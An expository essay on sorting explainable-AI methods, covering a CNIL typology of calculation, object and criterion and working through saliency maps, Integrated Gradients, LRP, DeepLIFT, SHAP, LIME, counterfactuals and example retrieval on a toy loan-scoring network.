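# Classifying explanation methods for machine-learning models by calculation, object and criterion of correctness

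## Explanation methods and the three questions used to sort them

An explanation method is a procedure that takes a trained machine-learning model, and often one input to that model, and returns information meant to make the model's behaviour understandable. Researchers call the field that produces these methods explainable AI (xAI). *Explainable AI techniques* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025) puts the number of papers published in the field in 2024 at 5,500. The methods have little in common beyond their purpose. One produces a heat map over a photograph, another picks out three training images that resemble the input image, and a third scores each entry on a loan application.

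Anyone who wants to compare such methods, or choose one, has to sort them first. The same three authors, writing for the French data-protection authority CNIL, propose sorting them by three questions: what kind of calculation a method uses, what it examines, and what makes its explanation correct. To see how these questions divide the methods, readers need a few basic concepts and some older distinctions that most writers on the subject take for granted.

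### Models, input features and gradients

A model here is a function that takes in numbers and returns numbers. Training sets the function's inner constants, its parameters, from examples. *Explaining AI systems, a problem renewed by the success of deep learning* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025) illustrates what is distinctive about training with a simplified example of telling cats from giraffes. A researcher using the older approach knows that giraffes have long necks, so she writes a program that measures how much of the animal the neck takes up. In her labelled photographs, the neck exceeds 30% of the body for 97% of the giraffes and 5% of the cats. She has the program return "giraffe" above 30% and "cat" otherwise, and it labels 93% of new photographs correctly. A researcher using the newer approach chooses the layout of a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic units arranged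 in layers, without specifying anything about necks. He feeds it labelled photographs and, whenever it gives the wrong label, alters the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and his students cut the best error rate on the ImageNet picture collection by about ten points, using a network with 60 million parameters. Nobody chose the values of those parameters for reasons that could be looked up later. Anyone with the network can inspect every multiplication in it, but a list of multiplications does not amount to a reason, because it has no direct connection with anything the network's makers believed about the things pictured, such as peacocks or tree frogs. This is usually what people mean when they call a neural network a "black box", although the phrase has a second meaning, discussed below.

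CNIL uses a smaller network to show how explanation methods work. The network takes a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the image is to contain the digit 0. It receives each image as a list of 28 × 28 = 784 numbers, one intensity per pixel, and each number is an input feature. (Some researchers also use "feature" to mean a pattern of activity inside a network.) Here, x is the whole list and f(x) is the score.

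The gradient of f at x is then a list of 784 derivatives, one per pixel. Each derivative is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel's intensity changes and the other 783 stay put. Taken together they give the best linear approximation to the network in the neighbourhood of the image. For small changes h₁, …, h₇₈₄ to the pixels,

f(x + h) ≈ f(x) + (∂f/∂x₁)h₁ + … + (∂f/∂x₇₈₄)h₇₈₄.

Suppose an image shows a clear 0 and scores 0.80. A pixel on the ring of the digit has a derivative of 0.4, a pixel in the empty middle has −0.6, and a pixel in the corner has 0.001. Raising each pixel separately by 0.1 gives predicted scores of 0.84, 0.74 and 0.8001. The middle pixel matters most to the score, and it matters because it is blank, so a map of importance has to use the size of the derivative and ignore its sign. Colouring every pixel by that size is already an explanation method, the saliency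 map of Simonyan and colleagues. GradCAM, a later, related method, colours larger areas of the image, which people find easier to read than single pixels.

The approximation holds only for inputs close to the image. For example, raising the ring pixel by a full unit makes the formula give a score of 1.20, although scores must lie between 0 and 1.

### The customary distinctions

Some models can be explained without a separate calculation. The neck program returned "giraffe" for a certain photograph because the neck took up 41% of the animal, which is above the 30% threshold. Berkouk (2022), in *Le champ de l'Explainable AI*, a set of lecture slides that prepared the CNIL project, calls such systems interpretable by construction; "built-in" is a common English equivalent. Explaining a neural network requires a further calculation after training, and an explanation obtained in that way is post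 hoc.

The distinction is less tidy in practice. Even a built-in explanation may be unavailable. Berkouk and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Merigoux on public administrations that run plain rule-based systems but cannot explain the results, because the code is decades old and programmers have added each change in the law on top of earlier ones. The use of the term "post hoc" also varies. In their survey of techniques, Berkouk and colleagues reserve it for methods that explain a result with similar training examples, but by the ordinary definition every method in the survey is post hoc, including gradient maps.

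A local explanation concerns the output for one input, and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour in general. The saliency map is local because another image of a 0 gives another map. As an example of a global explanation, Berkouk and colleagues describe a channel that Yosinski and colleagues found in an image network, number 151 in the fifth convolutional layer. This channel, a group of units that apply one filter across the whole picture, becomes active where there are faces. The pattern of activity from a single photograph is as local as a saliency map, and we can say that the channel detects faces only if it responds to them in many photographs. "Local" and "global" therefore describe how widely the resulting statement applies, and the same measurement can serve for both.

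Explanation methods also differ in the access they require. White-box methods need some or all of the model's internals, while black-box methods need only the ability to supply inputs and read outputs. "Black box" here refers to what the investigator may see, so a researcher can treat even a fully published network as a black box. The type of access affects how much computation is needed. For example, an investigator who cannot differentiate the digit network can estimate its 784 derivatives by running the original image, raising a single pixel slightly, running the network again, and dividing the change in the score by the change in the pixel. Doing this for every pixel takes 785 runs, including the one on the original image.

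LIME, a related and widely used black-box method by Ribeiro and colleagues, runs the model on many inputs near x and fits a linear model to the outputs by regression. The fitted model is the explanation. Berkouk and colleagues point out that this is a weakness for images, because inputs that contain more numbers require more runs for a stable fit. The saliency map and LIME are both meant to provide much the same thing, a linear approximation of f near one input, but they require different access to the model. Classifying them by access alone puts two similar methods at opposite ends, which suggests that a single distinction is not enough.

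### Trees and typologies

One of the two ways to combine several distinctions is to arrange them in a tree, where each later question applies only within the branch reached by the earlier answers. The CNIL survey has this form. It divides methods into local and global, local methods into white-box and black-box, and white-box methods into gradient methods and methods that retrieve training examples. The black-box branch contains LIME and SHAP. SHAP scores each feature by comparing results with and without it. The survey divides global methods differently, into attempts to match single neurons with human concepts and attempts to find patterns spread over many neurons, known as mechanistic interpretability.

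This layout works well as an introduction, but it has gaps as a classification because it divides methods by access to the model only on the local side. For example, a small decision tree fitted to imitate a model's outputs over an entire data set is both a global and a black-box method, and the layout has no place for it.

A typology, by contrast, classifies every item by the answers to the same set of questions. The questions are the axes, and an item's position is its combination of answers. Four possible answers on one axis, three on another and two on the last give 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 positions, but a reader has to learn only nine definitions. Some positions may be empty, either because nobody has tried the combination or because it makes no sense, as with a built-in explanation for a user who sees only inputs and outputs.

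Such axes can be independent by definition or in fact, and the two senses are easily confused. Axes are independent by definition when the meaning of the words alone does not make an answer on one axis determine the answer on another. They are independent in fact when, among existing methods, knowing one answer does not help in guessing another. A typology needs axes that are independent by definition. Whether they are also independent in fact is an empirical question, and a typology with strongly correlated axes would still be a typology, only a less informative one.

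The categories on each axis must also meet two standard requirements. They must be mutually exclusive, so that no method belongs to two of them, and exhaustive, so that every method belongs to at least one. Each method then has exactly one value on the axis. In symbols, if M is the set of methods and C₁, …, Cₙ are the categories, the requirements are that Cᵢ ∩ Cⱼ is empty whenever i and j differ, and that C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ = M.

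The white-box branch of the CNIL survey shows how a scheme can fail the first requirement. "Gradient methods" is a label for a calculation, and "methods that retrieve training examples" is a label for what the method looks at and returns. A procedure that used gradients to find the training images most responsible for an output would belong in both. With separate axes the overlap disappears, since the gradient goes on the axis of calculation and the training images go on the axis of objects. (The authors make no claim to be exhaustive, so the second requirement is not one they fail.)

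Even with separate axes, a method can fit more than one category on a single axis, for example if it inspects both pixels and internal units. The classification must then allow two values on that axis, add a mixed category, or split the method into steps and classify each one. Adding an "other" category makes the classification exhaustive, but that category does not describe the methods placed in it.

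### The three questions

Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, of CNIL, presented their typology in two conference talks in July 2024. The abstract of one talk, *The field of explainable AI* (2024), names three dimensions and gives a question for each. The technical dimension is "what kind of calculation is used?", the empirical dimension is "what is being looked at?", and the ontological dimension is "what makes the explanation right?" Plainer names for them are the calculation, object and criterion axes.

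For the saliency map of the digit 0, the calculation question is fairly easy to answer, because the method differentiates a score. The object question is less clear. The map assigns importance to the pixels of one image, but the calculation passes through the network's parameters, so a person could reasonably answer with either. The criterion question is harder still. The map could be judged right if small changes to the pixels move the score as the map indicates, if someone who looks at it learns what the network responds to in zeros generally, or if it agrees with the parts of the figure that a human reader would point to. A map could pass one of these tests and fail the others. In their later survey, Berkouk and colleagues come closest to answering this question when they contrast the correlation on which gradient maps rest with the analogy on which training examples rest.

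"Ontological" is a curious label for the third question. Ontology is the study of what exists, while a question about what makes an explanation right seems to belong to epistemology, the study of knowledge and justification. The abstract gives no reason for the label, and the 2025 survey by the same authors describes differences over what constitutes an explanation as epistemological. The label matters little, but a reader who tried to infer the third question's categories from it might start listing kinds of entities, which is closer to the subject of the second question.

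The typology came out of a study of the xAI literature. *A new project on explainable artificial intelligence* (Pialat, 2024), a CNIL notice about the project, gives the full search that the team ran on Semantic Scholar, a search engine for scientific papers. The team searched for publications from 1970 onwards that matched at least one of eleven phrases. Six concern models ("model interpretability", "model explanations", "explaining models" and close variants), and five are names for the field, such as "explainable AI", "XAI" and "interpretable AI". The search returned about 12,000 publications, with titles, authors, abstracts, venues and citation counts. Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025), in *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?*, report that the corpus had grown to more than 16,000 publications by the following summer.

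A search of this kind finds papers that use the field's vocabulary, which are only some of the papers that explain models. The eleven phrases do not include "mechanistic interpretability", "saliency", "feature attribution" or "counterfactual explanation", so the search would miss a paper that used one of those terms and none of the eleven. This does little harm to a study of how a community describes itself, but it matters more for a typology meant to cover the methods themselves, because the papers used to derive its axes may underrepresent whole families of technique.

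Because 12,000 papers were too many to read closely, the authors first categorised the whole corpus and then analysed the content of what they call a "representatively diversified sample". *Heterogeneity without controversy* (Berkouk, 2024), the abstract of the other talk, specifies that this second step concerned the papers' mathematical content. The abstracts do not give the sample size or explain how the authors drew the sample. The phrase also combines two different aims, since a representative sample reproduces the proportions of the literature, while a diversified sample deliberately includes rare cases. A diversified sample is better for discovering what kinds of method exist. A representative one is better for estimating how common each kind is, but the authors publish no such frequencies.

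Berkouk and colleagues list the legal provisions that make explanation methods a matter for data-protection authorities. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain automated decisions can ask for useful information about the logic involved. French law requires public bodies that decide by algorithm to be able to explain the processing to the person concerned, in detail and intelligibly. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a right to clear explanations of the part that a high-risk system played in certain decisions. As quoted in the paper, none of these provisions specifies a method. Suppose that one bank gives a refused customer a saliency-style list of influential entries, and another gives three earlier applicants whom its network treated alike. Both have supplied an explanation of some sort, but to judge whether it suffices, a regulator needs to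 know what each would have to get right. Berkouk and colleagues therefore aim to identify the social conditions that produce such a variety of techniques and to help regulators make sense of them.

### The sociology behind the proposal

Most of the team's publications concern the researchers rather than the methods. Berkouk and colleagues find that the vocabulary of "explainability" grows suddenly from 2016 and gradually displaces the older "interpretability", around the time DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, launched its Explainable AI programme. (They date the launch to 2015 in that article, but Pialat gives 2016 in the project notice.) *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a review with its own analysis of authors' keywords in the Scopus database, places a shift towards "explainable AI" around 2018 and notes that the GDPR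 took effect that year. The two analyses use different databases and measures, so the dates need not conflict. Each analysis shows only that two things happened at about the same time.

According to Berkouk and colleagues, reviews are proportionally at least five times as common in xAI as in comparable computer science topics, and their classification schemes compete with one another. A well-known example is *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), from which the CNIL authors borrow a diagram of the aims and audiences of explanation. The factor of five depends on which topics count as comparable, but the article does not list them, and the 2024 project notice mentions only one control field, research on fairness in AI.

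The team also found that nearly 60% of the 100 most-cited authors in xAI had published nothing on deep learning before they took up xAI. Medicine is the second most productive discipline in the field, after computer science. Only 10 of the 100 most-cited authors in AI appear in the xAI database, and just one of them wrote or co-wrote any of the 100 most-cited xAI papers. The figure of 10 may be too low, because the search terms would miss a prominent deep-learning researcher who studies the insides of networks but calls the work something else.

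The paper concludes from these findings that xAI works as a "shield". On this view, the field sits between the builders of AI and the outside world, absorbing criticism and regulatory demands so that core AI research can carry on undisturbed. This role also keeps the field unsettled, because it has to satisfy too many different demands to agree on foundations. The paper adds that no individual researcher need intend any of this. As further support, it cites negative results, including one by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) showing that some popular methods may in certain cases do no better than a random explanation. It notes that such results have changed practice in xAI far less than impossibility theorems changed research on fairness.

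This is a hypothesis, as Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) say in *The explainability of AI in the era of deep learning*. The figures fit it, but they also fit a simpler account in which doctors and engineers had to use networks that others had built, needed explanations of them, and wrote the papers themselves. A field with many kinds of user may lack common foundations because its users have different questions, whether or not the lack of them protects anyone. Telling the two accounts apart would require evidence on funding or on how developers use explanations, and the team has published neither.

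### What the authors have not published

The three questions appear only in the two abstracts of July 2024. Neither abstract lists categories for any axis, classifies even one method as an example, or includes coded data. The open archive of Sciences Po, a Paris university, has the abstract of each talk but no paper. CNIL's laboratory website lists eight joint pieces by the three authors, the newest from 8 July 2025. The laboratory's articles on AI run to September 2026, but none published after the July 2025 piece is about explainability. No full paper on the typology seems to have followed, in French or in English.

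More surprisingly, the authors did not use the typology in their 2025 survey of techniques, where it would have fit naturally. The survey sorts methods into local and global. They say that they are singling out one criterion, but they don't mention the three they had announced a year earlier. Perhaps they thought a tree would be easier for a general audience.

Because the categories and coded examples are missing, nobody can check whether the categories on each axis are exclusive or exhaustive, or whether two people applying the questions separately would give the same answers. Anyone who wanted to rebuild the evidence would have to start again from the search terms, because Pialat said in the project notice that the project would end in September 2025 and that the team would then delete the processed data. The questions are still clear enough to use, but the categories listed under them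 below come from other authors' work, and CNIL is not responsible for them.

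## The kinds of calculation explanation methods use

CNIL asked what kind of calculation an explanation method uses but did not list the possible answers. Papers on particular groups of methods give partial lists. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, separate methods that alter the input and rerun the model from methods that send a signal backwards through the network. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish four families of attribution methods, which give each input feature a score, but leave out counterfactuals and training examples. A list for the whole field needs about six entries: differentiating the model, redistributing its output backwards, removing parts of the input, fitting a simpler model, searching for a changed input, and comparing the input with training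 examples.

A model small enough to work through by hand helps to tell these apart. Suppose a lender's network takes an applicant's income x₁ and savings x₂, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and returns the score

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂).

The network has one hidden unit, h = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), and outputs 1 − h. The function max(0, u) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a standard part of neural networks. An applicant, Ana, has an income of 0.9 and savings of 0.6. These add up to 1.5, so h is 0 and she gets the maximum score of 1.

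### Differentiation

The saliency map takes a network, an image and a class such as "dog". The digit network described earlier had a single output, but most image classifiers compute a score S_c for every class c, and Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, differentiate the score of the chosen class. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so they keep the largest of the three derivatives:

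Mᵢⱼ = maxₖ |∂S_c/∂Iᵢⱼₖ|,

where Iᵢⱼₖ is the intensity of colour k at row i and column j. The map costs little, because backpropagation, the procedure that also serves to train networks, applies the chain rule from the output back to the input and obtains every derivative in a single backward pass. The user still has to choose which output to differentiate and whether to keep the signs.

For Ana, both derivatives are zero, because a slight change in either her income or her savings leaves her score at 1. The derivatives correctly describe the effect of small changes, but they don't show what produced her score. Shrikumar and colleagues call this problem saturation and illustrate it with a network of the same shape.

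Grad-CAM differentiates with respect to units inside the network. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, which are small grids recording how strongly each filter responds at each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the maps A¹, A², … of the last convolutional layer, each with Z cells, and compute

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S_c/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ and L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

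The weight αₖ is the average derivative over map k, and L is the heat map. Suppose there are two maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where their activations are 2 and 1 gets 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. A cell where they are 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which the ReLU turns into 0. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because the regions with those values probably belong to other classes.

For two well-known networks in Selvaraju and colleagues' paper, the heat map is a 14 × 14 grid, which has to be stretched to cover the image. The method needs one forward pass and only part of a backward pass, since it doesn't have to calculate derivatives all the way back to the pixels. The main choice is which layer to use, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers were much worse at picking out the class in question.

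Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by collecting derivatives on the way to the input, rather than only at the input itself. It requires a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, move in a straight line from the baseline to the input x and give feature i the score

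IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where α is the fraction of the distance covered. For Ana, take a baseline with no income and no savings. At fraction α her two entries add up to 1.5α, so the score stops rising at α = 2/3. Both derivatives are 1 before that point and 0 after it, which makes both integrals 2/3. Income gets 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 and savings get 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. Together these equal f(x) − f(x′) = 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

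A program approximates the integral by averaging the derivatives at m points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Completeness provides a check on m, which is too small if the scores do not add up to the difference in output.

The baseline affects the result a great deal. If we compare Ana with a typical applicant who has an income of 0.2 and savings of 0.6, the score rises only from 0.8 to 1. Income gets all of that increase and savings get nothing, because Ana's savings are the same as the typical applicant's. Similarly, in the digit 0 example, the saliency map gave the blank pixel in the middle more importance than the pixel on the ring. If the background and the baseline are both black, Integrated Gradients has to give that middle pixel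 exactly zero, whatever its derivative.

The straight line from baseline to input is also a choice. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), other paths preserve completeness but may give different scores to two features that play identical roles in the model. The alternatives Sarpong and Commey list include a path whose direction depends on the gradients along it and one that starts from a blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it.

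### Redistributing the output backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works back from the output to the input, but it hands down shares of the output instead of derivatives. In the version that Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, derive first, the output unit starts with a relevance equal to f(x). Each unit k then divides its relevance Rₖ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed during the forward pass:

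Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ.

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to k, and the sum runs over every unit that feeds k. A unit that feeds several others adds up the shares it gets from them and divides the total among its own inputs by the same rule. This repeats layer by layer until the relevance reaches the input features. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the features' scores add up to f(x). *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compares this conservation to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits.

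Suppose a unit has relevance 1 and two units feed it, contributing 3 and −1. Dividing each contribution by their sum, 2, gives shares of 1.5 and −0.5. The negative share marks a unit that worked against the result. But if the contributions are 3 and −2.99, the sum is 0.01 and the shares are 300 and −299. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a common remedy, which is to add a small constant ε to the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the shares shrink to about 27.3 and −27.2, but they add up to about 0.09 instead of 1, because the rule conserves relevance exactly only when ε is zero.

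Bach and colleagues define LRP by conservation rather than by a particular formula, but they point out that conservation alone guarantees little. They construct a rule that satisfies conservation but gives every input a share with the same sign as the output, so no part of a cat image could count against "cat". The user therefore has to choose a rule, often a different one for each kind of layer.

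The basic rule also has a problem with Ana's network. Her h is 0, so the hidden unit contributes nothing to the output, and the whole score of 1 comes from the constant in 1 − h. The rule then divides by zero. Counting the constant as a contributor avoids this, but the constant then receives all the relevance, and income and savings receive none.

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, avoids this by redistributing a difference. It runs the network on the input and on a reference input, and records the activation of every unit both times. Write Δt for the difference between the two activations of a unit t. The method divides Δt among the units that feed t so that their contributions add up to Δt. Each contribution equals the feeding unit's own difference times a multiplier. For a linear connection the multiplier is the weight, and for a ReLU with input u and output y, a rule known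 as Rescale sets it to

m = Δy/Δu.

A multiplier is the slope of the straight line between the reference point and the actual point, whereas a derivative is the slope at the actual point. Multipliers combine across layers as derivatives do under the chain rule.

With zero income and zero savings as the reference, the quantity 1 − x₁ − x₂ falls from 1 at the reference to −0.5 for Ana, while h falls from 1 to 0. The multiplier is therefore −1/−1.5 = 2/3. Ana's income lowers the inner quantity by 0.9, which lowers h by 0.6 and raises the score by 0.6. Her savings raise the score by 0.4. Integrated Gradients gave the same results, but DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, plus a forward pass for the reference.

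Shrikumar and colleagues say that choosing the reference requires knowledge of the subject. They use a black image for handwritten digits. For DNA sequences, they use either the background frequencies of the four letters or the average over several shuffled copies of the sequence. They also offer a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative differences separately. For a network that computes the smaller of two inputs, Rescale assigns all the credit to one input, although both determine which is smaller.

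Redistribution depends on how the network is wired as well as on what it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that return the same output for every input:

p(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and q(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

At the input (3, 1), p and q both return 1. With (0, 0) as the reference, the Rescale rule assigns the features 1.5 and −0.5 in p, but 2 and −1 in q. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule can therefore treat equivalent networks differently, although Sarpong and Commey list it among the methods that treat them alike.

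### Removing parts of the input

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the model. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, cover one portion of an image after another to see which ones matter to the classifier. The score of a patch p is the drop in output when p is covered:

φₚ = f(x) − f(x without p).

The model runs once for each position of the patch. Sliding a 4 × 4 pixel patch over a 28 × 28 image one pixel at a time takes 25 × 25 = 625 runs, plus one for the original image. The user chooses the size of the patch and what to fill it with, such as black, grey, or a blurred version of the pixels it covers.

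With zero as the replacement value, removing Ana's income lowers her score from 1 to 0.6, a drop of 0.4. Removing her savings lowers it to 0.9, a drop of 0.1. The two drops add up to 0.5, only half of her score. For an applicant with an income of 1 and savings of 1, both drops would be zero, because either entry alone is enough to give the same score.

Shapley values deal with this by removing features in every possible combination. They come from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way of dividing a joint payoff among players. Let N be the set of all d features, and let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the subset S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

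φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i, so φᵢ is the average amount that i adds when the features arrive in random order. If Ana's income arrives first, it adds 0.9 and her savings then add 0.1. If her savings arrive first, they add 0.6 and her income adds 0.4. The averages are 0.65 for income and 0.35 for savings, and they account for the whole score.

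An exact calculation needs v(S) for all 2ᵈ subsets, which is 4 for the loan model and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of the digit network. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at roughly 20 features, or about a million subsets. Most programs therefore estimate the values from a sample. Each sampled ordering still takes about one run of the model per feature, or 10,000 runs for an image of 100 × 100 pixels, as Sundararajan and colleagues note. For models made of decision trees, however, the TreeSHAP algorithm computes exact values in a number of steps proportional to TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth. With 100 trees of 32 leaves and depth 5, TLD² is 80,000.

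The formula leaves open what it means for a feature to be absent. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define SHAP values as the Shapley values that result when v(S) is the model's expected output given the known features:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

That expectation is hard to estimate, so they simplify it: if the features are independent, a program can fill in the missing ones with values from other records, called background data, and average the outputs. Suppose the background data for Ana are two applicants, one with no income or savings and the other with an income of 0.2 and savings of 0.6. Then v(S) is 0.4 with nothing known, 0.95 with only her income known, 0.7 with only her savings known, and 1 with both known. Her Shapley values become 0.425 for income and 0.175 for savings, which add up to the difference between her score of 1 and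 the background average of 0.4.

In real data, features are seldom independent. If high earners nearly always have savings, combining a high income with someone else's empty savings account creates an applicant unlike anyone in the training data. Researchers disagree about whether this matters. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour filling in values regardless of correlations, because the conditional version, which takes correlations into account, confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the alternative tests the model on cases that never arise. Ignoring correlations seems better for learning what the function f does with each entry, and the conditional version for learning what an entry reveals about the likely score. *shapr* (2025) presents R and Python software for the conditional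 version.

### Fitting a surrogate

A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to imitate the model under study, and the explanation consists of the surrogate's contents. For a local surrogate such as LIME, the procedure begins by dividing the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a text, the parts are words. In an image they are superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels. LIME then draws a large number of random masks. A mask z is a list of zeros and ones, one for each part, and it produces an altered input x_z that keeps the parts marked 1 and replaces the others. For an image, as Lundberg and Lee describe the method, a replaced patch takes the average colour of its surroundings. The program runs the model on every altered input, gives each a weight π(z) that shrinks with its distance from the original, and finds the simple model g that minimises

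Σ_z π(z) [f(x_z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g).

The term Ω(g) penalises complexity, for example by favouring a g that relies on few parts. Usually g is linear, g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + …, and its coefficients φᵢ are the explanation. The method requires one model run per mask plus a regression, which is normally fast.

Using superpixels weakens Berkouk and colleagues' objection to LIME that images have too many pixels for a stable fit. With 50 superpixels, the regression has 50 coefficients and a constant, however many pixels the image has. The objection applies in full only if the program alters pixels one by one. However, an explanation based on superpixels depends on how the program divided the image, and it cannot single out anything smaller than a superpixel.

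Ana's application has only two parts and four masks, so a program can use all of them. If zero replaces a removed entry, the four scores are 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0. Let the weight halve with each entry removed. The best linear fit, without a penalty, is then about

g(z) = 0.22 + 0.57z₁ + 0.27z₂.

For Ana herself, the fit gives 1.06 instead of 1, because the procedure does not require the surrogate to be exact at the input it is meant to explain. The coefficients also depend on the weighting and on how the input is altered. Weighting all four masks equally changes them to 0.65 and 0.35. If the program shifted her entries slightly instead of removing them, every output would be 1 and both coefficients would be 0. Sundararajan and colleagues object more generally that nothing ensures that the sampled neighbourhood extends beyond a flat part of the function.

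Kernel SHAP uses the same kind of regression to estimate Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee drop the penalty and replace LIME's distance weights with

π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |z|) × |z| × (d − |z|)],

where |z| is the number of parts kept and C(d, |z|) is the number of ways of choosing that many parts from d. With four features, masks that keep one part or three have a weight of 0.25, and masks that keep two have a weight of 0.125. An almost empty input thus counts for as much as an almost complete one, although it is much further from the original. The two masks that keep nothing and everything have infinite weight, which means that the surrogate must match the model exactly on both. For Ana this requires φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 1. The closest fit to the remaining outputs, 0.9 and 0.6, is then 0.65 and 0.35, the Shapley values found above.

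*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) notes that changing the weights in this regression produces several other recognisable quantities. In an earlier version of their work, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), Lundberg and Lee find that their weights and LIME's standard ones give features noticeably different credit for nonlinear effects. A complete Kernel SHAP regression would need all 2ᵈ masks, so programs sample them too. The shapr software, for example, draws masks with probabilities proportional to the weights and always includes the empty and full masks.

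A global surrogate, such as the decision tree mentioned earlier, imitates a model over an entire data set and leaves out the distance weights. The user chooses which inputs to fit the tree on and how large it may grow. A small tree is easy to read but may be wrong about many individual cases.

### Searching for a changed input

A counterfactual explanation gives an altered version of the input that would have received a different result. Suppose the lender accepts scores of at least 0.8. Ben, with an income of 0.3 and savings of 0.2, scores 0.5 and is refused. An explanation might tell him that he would have been accepted with savings of 0.5. For an input x and a required score t, the method looks for

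x* = the input z with the smallest distance D(x, z) such that f(z) ≥ t.

The output is another input, or a list of the differences between the two, and no feature gets a score.

The main task is choosing D. Ben's entries must rise by 0.3 in total. If D is the sum of the absolute changes, every way of dividing the 0.3 between income and savings is equally good. If D is the ordinary straight-line distance, the only best answer is to raise both by 0.15. If D is the sum of the absolute changes but counts income double because income is harder to change, the best answer is to raise savings alone by 0.3. The user also has to decide which entries may change, since Ben cannot act on advice to become younger.

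The amount of computation is harder to state than for the other methods because it depends on the search. With access to derivatives, a program can start at x and adjust the input step by step, using one forward and one backward pass per step. Without derivatives, it has to try candidates, which usually takes many more runs of the model. For a complicated model, either procedure may stop at a change that works but is not the smallest possible.

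For images, the smallest change may explain nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues, warning against badly chosen baselines, mention that tiny, carefully designed alterations can give an image a misleading score. A search that minimises the distance in pixel values is likely to find such an alteration, which a person comparing the two images would not see. Restricting the search to plausible images is one way to prevent this. Sarpong and Commey describe one such method, FIDO-CA, which fills in the altered regions using a model trained to generate images.

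Anchors, a rule-based method, also searches, but for conditions under which the result almost always stays the same. For Ana, who was accepted, "income of at least 0.8" would be enough, since no level of savings could then bring her score below the threshold. Simonyan and colleagues start from a blank image instead of a particular input and adjust it to maximise S_c(I) − λ‖I‖², where ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ controls how strongly the search avoids extreme values. The result is a picture of what raises the score for "dog" in general. They maximise the raw score rather than the probability the network derives from it, because a probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

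### Comparing with training examples

An explanation may also consist of training examples that the network processes in much the same way as the input. To find them, a program runs the input x through the network and records the activations a(x) of a chosen layer. It does the same for every training example xₙ, computes the distances ‖a(x) − a(xₙ)‖, and returns the few closest examples. Berkouk and colleagues reproduce an illustration by Kenny and colleagues in which each handwritten digit comes with three training images. The retrieved images show that a misread 8 was closer to a 3 and a misread 9 was closer to a 4, whereas a heat map of either digit would not have shown what it had been mistaken for.

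The activations of the training examples need to be computed only once and then stored. The network of Simonyan and colleagues was trained on 1.2 million images and had a layer of 4,096 units. Storing that layer's activations for every image would take about 4.9 billion numbers, or some 20 gigabytes at four bytes each. Each explanation then requires one run of the network and a search through the stored activations. The method also requires the training data themselves. When these are records of people, the explanation given to one person discloses information about others.

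The choice of layer determines what "similar" means. The loan network's only hidden unit, h, is 0 for Ana, for an applicant with an income of 1 and no savings, and for one with savings of 1 and no income. All three match perfectly at that layer, although their applications have little in common. Ana can correctly conclude that the network does not distinguish between them. Determining whether training on the retrieved examples affected the network requires other calculations, such as influence functions.

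### Quantities and procedures

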